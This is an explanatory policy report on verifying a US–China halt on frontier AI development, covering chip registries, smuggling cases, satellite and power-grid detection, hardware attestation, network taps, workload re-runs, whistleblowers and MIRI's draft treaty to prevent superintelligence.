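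That range is too wide to check a declaration against. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so its total was between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, American analysts using these figures could not tell whether the declaration was complete or left out 1.3 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat public data on Chinese systems as a lower bound. Intelligence agencies may know more, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate. Chinese analysts would have a much larger stock to count in the United States, but its main owners publish accounts.

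### Checking chips on site

Once a government has listed its data centers and their contents, inspectors can visit to check the list. They don't need to check every chip. If a state had moved 1,000 chips out of a site listed as holding 50,000, inspectors who looked for 150 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to move chips out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors also check the design of a declared data center for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors check the design of a plant.

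*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that the United States could use within about a year to enforce its export controls. The paper rates in-person visits as highly effective but costly. Checks of shipping documents are cheap but weak, because smugglers can forge paperwork. Video inspections fall between the two, since someone could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

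Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors who expect such deception can guard against it fairly easily by switching the machines on and checking everyone's credentials.

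Inspectors also need to know how many chips they should find. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. An inspector with only the second number would not have known that any were missing. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that in several other smuggling cases, investigators worked out what had happened months or years later, from shipping and payment records. That may be soon enough for a criminal trial, but inspectors would need answers much faster during a halt.

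A faster method is to verify the chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. Using several servers in different places narrows the location further. The method cannot locate disconnected chips, though a large number going offline at once would be a warning.

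Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could put this into practice in about a year using security features that chips already have. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. The estimates differ mostly because the two pairs have different opponents in mind. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling expensive, while Scher and Thiergart want to withstand the most capable governments, which might extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location. As a quicker alternative to new chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest sealing existing ones in tamper-proof enclosures with a small security processor. They expect development to take one to two years and production in quantity to take another year.

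### Looking for undeclared sites

The largest data centers are very hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through permits, company documents and satellite images. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the biggest, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI also estimates the size of Chinese sites, with some error. In November it lowered its estimate for Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents and from 184 to 170 MW, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

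Analysts recognize a data center from above mainly by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this equipment is less distinctive at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs the kind of cooling plant that normally serves a much larger building. One with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with nothing outside to identify it. They also cite a test of an automated image classifier that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and they acknowledge that their detection threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

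Electricity use can reveal much smaller clusters, but only to someone who can trust the meters. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find loads of that size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

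Parshall's analysis covers a government searching its own country and leaves out sites that generate their own power. The Chinese government could use the method to police Chinese companies. But if the government were cheating, it could alter the data before any American saw them, so the United States would need its own sensors on the Chinese grid. China would need its own sensors on the American grid for the same reason.

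The remaining source of evidence is whistleblowers. Engineers, construction workers and suppliers may know about a site that satellites could not identify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblower programs to remain useful even if developers split training across relatively small clusters. But smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records, and harsh punishment for leaks will deter some people from reporting. It is hard to rely on this method alone because nobody can predict how likely someone is to come forward.

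### A hidden cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose a government leaves 20,000 H100s off its declaration and uses them to train one model with 10^27 FLOP, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025. Parshall works through almost the same case. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a training run typically achieves about 40% of that, or 8 × 10^14. The cluster performs about 1.4 × 10^24 operations a day, so the training run takes two years. Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, and cooling adds roughly 60%, so the cluster draws about 32 MW. The table applies the same assumptions to clusters of other sizes and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment of how visible each would be if nobody tried to hide it.

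| H100s | Power | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 MW | 40 years | 400 years | Looks like an ordinary building |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 4 years | 40 years | Hard to distinguish |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 5 months | 4 years | Mostly detectable |
| 100,000 | 160 MW | 15 days | 5 months | Detectable |

Satellites would probably pick out the 20,000-chip cluster if it stood in a normal data center, since it draws three times as much power as the smallest sites they reliably find. They might well miss it if the government made some effort to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026)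 consider underground or disguised sites on land a more likely risk than undersea sites, partly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

Chip accounting would probably miss the cluster too. Its 20,000 chips are 0.1% of the world total in late 2025 and 3% of the median smuggling estimate, well within the margin of error of both figures. A registry that tracked chips from the factory would catch the diversion, but only for chips made after it began.

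Maintenance might expose a hidden cluster. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) derives from this a rate of about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have a failure about every two and a half hours, or about 7,000 in two years. The government would need technicians and a steady supply of spare parts at the site, and anyone involved could reveal its existence.

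If we assume, for illustration, a 5% chance each month of a leak or a revealing image, the chance of discovery over two years would be 71%, more than the 50% that deterred cheating in the two-state game. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in five months, leaving less time for a leak, but it would be much easier to see. A state hiding a single cluster of this size would therefore have reason to worry about being caught, but detection is not certain enough to reassure a nervous rival.

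### Why counting gets harder

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would rise from about 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 50 million in late 2026. A 5% accounting error would then amount to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, up from one million. A halt might slow this growth by removing some of the reasons to buy chips, but until one begins, each year adds more untracked hardware than the last.

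Chinese production is a smaller problem for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease toward 2030. As it does, foreign sales and customs records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories to keep count.

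Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites linked by ordinary internet connections. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt superintelligence development. His simulations suggest that developers could exceed every proposed limit on training compute using only sites too small to require registration under that treaty. He concludes that regulators cannot rely on finding large buildings. But the simulations extrapolate a long way, since the largest published run of this kind used about one two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. Costs also climb steeply with the size of the run.

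Spreading a secret training run across many sites is risky for the cheat, because inspectors need to find only one site to expose the whole network. Parshall considers a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over about 130 small sites, hidden among 235,000 American buildings that could house them. If inspectors visited 2,650 of those buildings at random each year, and always recognized a site when they saw one, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. A government could manage that many visits within its own borders, since US workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000 a year. It is hard to imagine rivals allowing each other that many, since even New START allowed only 18 inspections a year.

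Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because small data centers are hard to detect. They calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW of power, and a state could link 20 such sites to use 100,000 chips together. Most data centers also contain no AI chips, and some hold government secrets unrelated to AI, so searching them all would cause needless conflict. Rahman agrees that tracking chips is among the best defenses, since training across many sites is less efficient and therefore needs more chips. He recommends combining it with whistleblower programs, inspections of suspicious sites and ordinary intelligence work, but expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

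Better algorithms may be the most serious problem over the long run. Both Rahman and Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. A model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If a dangerous model requires 100,000 chips today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the requirement falls to 10,000, roughly the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find, after

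t = ln(10) / ln(g) years.

With g = 3, that takes 2.1 years. Rahman assumes that a treaty restricting research would slow progress to about 1.5-fold a year, which would extend this to 5.7 years. Controls on research would therefore give inspectors more time, as well as safety researchers. Unrestrained, automated AI research could make g much larger than 3.

A successful halt would, however, make small hidden clusters more useful than they are now, because longer training runs would become worthwhile. Today a developer gains nothing by starting a very long run, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will finish first. Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at current growth rates, but would be two years under a treaty that slowed growth in all three. Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes about 107,000 H100s in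 four and a half months, but only 20,000 in two years.

### How close counting is to ready

Scher and Thiergart rate chip registries, physical counts and satellite monitoring as highly feasible in less than a year. Joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data center might take up to two years, and chips that track their own location might take two to four. These estimates assume that governments are willing to admit inspectors. The methods feasible within a year use existing technology, but they need laws that require companies to report their chips, money for inspectors and the rival country's permission to visit. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the US agency that enforces export controls is already short of staff and modern technology, though its task is much smaller than verifying a halt. For registering and inspecting declared chips, a lack of political will is a bigger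 obstacle than technology.

Greater political will in one country does little to help it find chips that the other has already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips technically solved, at least in outline, but they think detecting hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail. They set aside legal and diplomatic obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so even their favorable conclusions are only about what is technically possible. They also warn against concentrating research money on detection just because it is the weakest part, since progress may be easier elsewhere.

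Governments could make AI chips easier to count by starting to track them before they reach any agreement. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks that should start early, and a country can register its own chips without a treaty. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold from now on would make up about 85% of the total in two years.

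## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even with a complete register of chips, inspectors would not know whether anyone was using them to break a halt. A single data center might run a bank's chatbot, a drug company's unpublished research, an air force's planning software and a forbidden training run, all on identical hardware. Only the training run would breach the agreement, but an inspector who looked closely enough to find it would probably see the rest as well.

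*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the country have chips that it hasn't declared? Registries and satellites help with the last question, while the other three concern work inside known buildings. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the question inspectors were worst at answering, so Baker and colleagues judge a scheme by its weakest part. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Smaller jobs could go undetected, which matters if a halt also bans research experiments.

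Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about algorithms and training across many sites. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI chips for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. A government can't just hand over the computer logs from secret work.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. If fully developed, any one of them could answer all four questions.

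| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Readiness in mid-2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of their own work | Early versions on sale, probably hackable | Owners or makers may tamper with chips, and many flaws are permanent |
| Network taps | Devices log the data passing between chips | Needs engineering and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
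| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, compared with re-run samples | Needs engineering and testing | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Could start soon | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Hard for other countries to check |

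If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. In the two-state game, that was enough for a state that only mildly preferred a halt. Real layers would be less independent, since a security service that could silence whistleblowers could probably also coach employees for interviews.

### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation starts at the factory, where the maker puts a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, a feature called secure boot lets it load only approved system software. That software could log the code and data that the chip processes and sign the log with the key. A second feature, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted so that only an agreed program can use it. Together, these features could let an inspector confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data without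 seeing any of them.

Companies already sell chips with these features, including Nvidia's H100. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployed service that starts its AI model only if the GPU's attestation passes a check. Users rely on the service to make that check, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists attestation on AI chips as needing research, mainly because existing versions do not cover jobs that run on many GPUs. It notes that Nvidia has suggested adding this in its next generation.

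Even with support for more GPUs, China would have to trust that the American designer had left no hidden functions in the chips, and the United States would have to trust that the Chinese owners had not extracted the keys. Baker and colleagues found that such security features have a mixed record at best, and that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly defeated those of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024 alone. Software updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the silicon usually last for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock is now several times larger. Harack and colleagues expect that even a politically acceptable new design would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI chips.

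Some designers would lock chips so that they slow down or stop working without regular permission. This would disable undeclared chips as well, but whoever granted permission could also switch off a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the inspected state issue its own licenses while inspectors watch. The inspectors could not block a violation, but they would still see it.

### Taps and re-run samples

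If neither side can trust the AI chips, inspectors can attach separate devices to the network cables. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes network taps that turn all traffic entering or leaving a group of chips into hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from data. Nobody can work backward from it to the data, but changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the inspected company keeps the data. If inspectors later ask about a particular hash, the company has to produce the original data, because a substitute would not match.

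The inspected state would still worry about what else a foreign device might send home. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter gives the state an exact copy of everything that leaves the tap. The state's own computers recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides have to trust the splitter, but it is made of fused glass fiber, so their experts can examine it under a microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar device, so far only as a schematic design.

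Hashes show that the company has not changed its records, but somebody still has to check what the records contain. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, explains that one country can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data center that both states build and guard. Cankaya proposes a small sealed facility inside the inspected company's site, so that confidential data never leaves the building.

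### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Suppose a halt bans general-purpose models more capable than today's but allows specialized ones trained with up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a limit invented for this example. An American company wants to train a model that reads medical scans, using 5,000 H100s for 30 days. At the rate assumed earlier, 8 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, the run totals about 10^25 FLOP. Chinese inspectors have to confirm that the company used the chips for this run and nothing else. The steps below adapt Cankaya's account of how inspectors would check a single inference request.

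The company first declares which chips it will use, the dates, the total compute and the kind of work. It also hands over hashes of its training code, its data and the versions of the model it saves during training.

During the run, taps hash the traffic and both governments record when each hash arrives. Monitoring is harder for training than for inference. An inference system can work in self-contained groups of a few hundred chips, with taps only on the cables that lead out. Chips in a training run exchange so much data that the monitored perimeter might have to enclose the whole cluster. Otherwise, inspectors would need taps on its much faster internal links, and would probably check random samples of the traffic.

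After the run, the inspectors divide the month into 2,880 intervals of 15 minutes and pick 60 at random, so the company cannot know in advance which ones they will pick. If the company used the chips for something else in 5% of the intervals, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those.

The company then supplies the data for those 60 intervals to the sealed facility. Three separate computer systems receive it, one trusted by the United States, one by China and one by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes, starts from a saved version of the model, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the company's. The sample is 15 hours of work for the whole cluster, so a facility with 500 similar chips would need about six days to repeat it. A program then checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the training data really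 consisted of medical scans.

A verdict leaves the room only if all three systems agree, and both governments see the same message. If the run passes, the Chinese inspectors learn that the samples matched the declaration. They already knew the site, the dates, the number of chips and the purpose. They do not see the model, the code or any patient's scan.

If the company cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the cause could be cheating, a wrong setting or a hardware fault. Seismologists had a similar problem telling earthquakes from nuclear tests. Cankaya leaves the rules for investigating such cases to the governments, which would need to agree on them before the first case arises. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room, but the lack of output can itself carry information. A machine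 built to fail on purpose could leak one bit with each failure, so the two sides would need to cap the number of faults they tolerate.

Inspectors who re-run a company's work may have to accept results that match only approximately, because different chips can round numbers differently, and this leaves some room for cheating. A company might also fabricate records of work it never did. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop better tests for such forgeries. They also point out that a run can comply with a technical rule, such as a ceiling on FLOP, and still produce a dangerous model.

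### Limits on links, and power meters

Inspectors might not need to know as much about how chips are used if they could make large training runs impractical. Limiting the links between groups of chips would obstruct training much more than inference. In training, many copies of a model process different data and must regularly exchange updates, while copies used for inference can run independently.

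*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data chips must send to train DeepSeek-R1 and to serve it to users. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and one round of updates to them takes about 1.34 terabytes. A group of 72 chips serving the model to users needs to send or receive only about 1.4 megabytes a second. If inspectors capped the group's outside link at that rate, one round of updates would take about 11 days to send, whereas a training step normally takes around ten seconds. A company could still train a model inside the group, but 72 H100 chips would need about 55 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

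Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small prototype with two machines, each containing two Nvidia A100 chips. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while generating text needed about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes a second, still under their proposed limit of one megabyte. They also tried a training method that shares updates once every 500 steps. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but the remaining bursts were large enough to trigger the alarm.

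Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install such monitors in a couple of person-weeks. But the prototype ran as software on machines that the inspected company would control, and they call it trivially spoofable. It also works better for some kinds of training than others. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so most of the work is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether a developer could make a model much more capable that way while staying below the limit. This is a serious gap for a halt, because a developer could start with a finished model that it was still allowed to run.

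Power meters are another way to see what chips are doing without reading their data. Training, inference and other work draw power in different patterns, and a chip doing extra work in secret should use more electricity or finish its declared work late. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, including some in which training was hidden among declared requests from users. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would need to interpret readings from very large numbers of chips working together. Baker and colleagues calculate that narrow margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

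### What employees could reveal

Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to intercept a report. They also suggest letting employees see some of what their employer had declared.

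Baker and colleagues worry that automation could make secret AI projects less likely to be reported by insiders. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a company could run a secret project with fewer people, though it would still need some to maintain the hardware. As an invented example, if each person who knew about a secret training run had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95% with 300 people and 26% with 30.

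Inspectors can also examine code and records and follow up on anything odd, which a fixed program cannot do. But human inspectors could later reveal secrets they remember. Harack and colleagues consider physically isolating volunteer inspectors who have seen secrets, and Baker and colleagues mention AI inspectors whose memories the two sides could wipe.

### What engineers have built so far

By late 2026 several groups had built working parts of a verification system, but nobody had shown a complete one that could police a treaty. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *Fides*, which describes an open-source software version of a tap, cites a status report in which Amodo rated most of the 17 engineering tasks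 for this approach as not started or not on track.

The startup Lucid Computing is setting up the most demanding test so far. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting several kinds of monitoring to 16 H100s doing real work at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plans, and the two will publish the results even if the system fails. The project runs for 18 months. Lucid says that the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

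None of these systems has publicly faced an attacker with a state's resources. Such an attacker could build a replica, practice on it in secret and use only the methods that worked every time. Cankaya sees one advantage for the defenders, since a state trying to cheat unnoticed fails if inspectors catch it even once.

Funders have so far spent little on the problem. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, and a 2025 program with expected spending of $2 million to $10 million on hardware-based methods, including some unrelated to verification. Even at the top of that range, the two programs would total $14.1 million, enough to buy only about 470 H100s.

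Estimates of how long the remaining work will take vary partly because they cover different stages. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, and to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, but these are goals for a system that nobody has built. The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, allows one to two years to develop the technology for its own proposed US–China agreement (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). The shortest estimates seem to leave little time for hostile testing, since Lucid has set aside 18 months for 16 chips.

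Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic despite their pessimistic assumptions. They find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. States could already check agreements to pool resources for a joint project and, to some extent, agreements to share chips or knowledge of risks, provided the sender accepts that the recipient might misuse them. With five years of serious effort, states could also verify rules for computing in data centers and perhaps a system for detecting AI emergencies. Harack and colleagues expect some activities to stay hard to check for political as well as technical reasons, above all the use of AI in weapons and other mobile devices. They also find that research and policy changes made now could lower the cost and security risks of a later agreement.

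The five-year estimate depends on governments investing in the hardware and letting a rival inspect it. Harack and colleagues write that without political will, AI computing "will remain largely unverifiable". Their estimate therefore cannot show that technical obstacles alone are delaying an agreement.

### Turning chips off instead

A halt could avoid most of these problems if the two countries switched off their large AI data centers. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the chips were off. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 160 megawatts at full load. If a company secretly restarted 10,000 of those chips at a site that was supposed to be off, power use would rise from near zero to about 16 megawatts. An ordinary meter on the power supply would show the increase, and seals and cameras could protect the meter and the chips.

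If the same site may keep serving customers, inspectors have to work out how much of its power goes to permitted work. Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. A steady error of that size would hide the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about five months. Inspectors would have to use taps or re-run samples to find that work.

A halt could also fall between these two, with companies running existing models but training nothing.

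| Form of halt | What may continue | What inspectors must establish | New technology needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | No work at large AI sites | The chips are off | Very little |
| Frozen models | Use of approved models | Nobody is training, and only approved models are running | Secure link limits and taps |
| Selective limit | Use of models, safety research and some training | What each large job is and whether it follows the rules | A full system for re-running samples |

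Freezing models is simpler to check than allowing some training, because inspectors can compare every running model with a short list of approved ones. A freeze still leaves the problem of reinforcement learning, and people could use an approved model for the AI research that the halt was meant to stop. Inspectors would need to sample what the models were doing as well as which models were running.

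A full shutdown needs the least new technology but the most political will. It would cut off hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. Both countries' armed forces would have to give up their large AI systems or seek an exemption, which would bring back the problem of secret work on permitted chips. A shutdown would also stop most of the safety research that alignment pessimists want to do during a halt. Inspectors would still have to look for undeclared sites.

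Inspectors could verify a shutdown of declared chips with existing tools. A government that says it cannot join any halt until engineers finish the workload checks is therefore also saying that it wants to keep its AI services running. That demand may be reasonable, but it reflects a judgment about whether a halt is worth losing those services. Two governments that were frightened enough could shut their large sites first and reopen them one at a time as inspectors became able to check their workloads.

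## MIRI's draft treaty to halt superintelligence development

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would require owners to switch off chips whose work inspectors cannot check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles and explains the precedents and reasoning behind them. The treaty would bar everyone from building superintelligence until researchers can do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, so the treaty has no end date. Companies could keep running existing models and developing specialized AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

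### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would have to agree unanimously on inspections, budgets and amendments. A technical body would keep the register of chips, coordinate monitoring and update the limits, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

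The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on their own analysis, so each would also use its own intelligence agencies to judge whether the other was complying.

### Limits on training and chips

The rules for a training run depend on how much compute it uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
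| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because better algorithms could reduce that amount. The limit on further training addresses reinforcement learning, which is a gap in schemes that only restrict the links between chips.

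Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Running at half their top speed, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. People with unregistered chips could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run would be impractical.

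Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and bring them under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Chip factories would have to stop making AI chips until inspectors could track their output.

The paper also includes a timetable for finding clusters of different sizes with the tracking methods described earlier. The time given for each size roughly matches how long a cluster of that size would need to complete a banned training run.

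| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the 120-day deadline, because the authors expect the smallest clusters to take up to two years to find. Developers could also try to link many unregistered clusters, as in Rahman's simulations. The draft bans such links, as well as research into training methods that would make them more useful.

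The treaty could take effect before any method for checking how chips are used at declared sites is ready, because the fallback is to turn those chips off.

### Research that chip counts cannot reveal

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make any fixed limit on compute less effective. Algorithmic efficiency usually triples in a year, but a single advance can bring a larger gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A different approach to AI might need very few chips.

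The restrictions would cover research on more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned work.

Much of this research needs little hardware. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, studied the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that about half of them took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. In a post on covert projects, MIRI estimates that the treaty's chip controls would prevent only about a third of algorithmic innovation, but cautions that this estimate is based on early research.

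Monitoring chips is more useful for catching people who try to apply a new method at scale than for catching small-scale research. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers need big training runs to test them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would compare the code of every training run above 10^22 FLOP with a list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. A secret team with a large hidden cluster could still test its ideas at scale.

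Otherwise, inspectors would have to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical, by the same estimate. They suggest interviewing these researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in companies that used to do frontier research. US nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each.

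*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Scher published in June 2026, lists 28 methods, from sting operations to AI systems that check a company's code. It suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US securities regulator does. The regulator pays people who report fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Automated code review would be hard to rely on, because inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI.

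Even a little continued research would matter in a halt lasting decades. MIRI guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. Efficiency would then improve about 1.44-fold a year instead of threefold. Over 20 years that compounds to a factor of about 1,500, so a training run at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could match one of 1.5 × 10^27 today. Scher's 2026 paper gives a guess that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it by 90–99%. If progress also fell by 90%, efficiency would improve only ninefold over 20 years. The technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but it would need to know how far secret research had advanced.

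Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban a weak point and a "question mark" in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty. The paper he published the following year still expresses uncertainty about how easy verification would be.

#### The case against banning research

Critics object that the ban would be hard to verify, would make ordinary scientific work a crime, and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech in the United States. Scher cites the nuclear secrecy laws, under which some information is classified as soon as anyone produces it. But he acknowledges that the courts have never settled whether those laws are constitutional. The main case, over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, ended before it reached a higher court.

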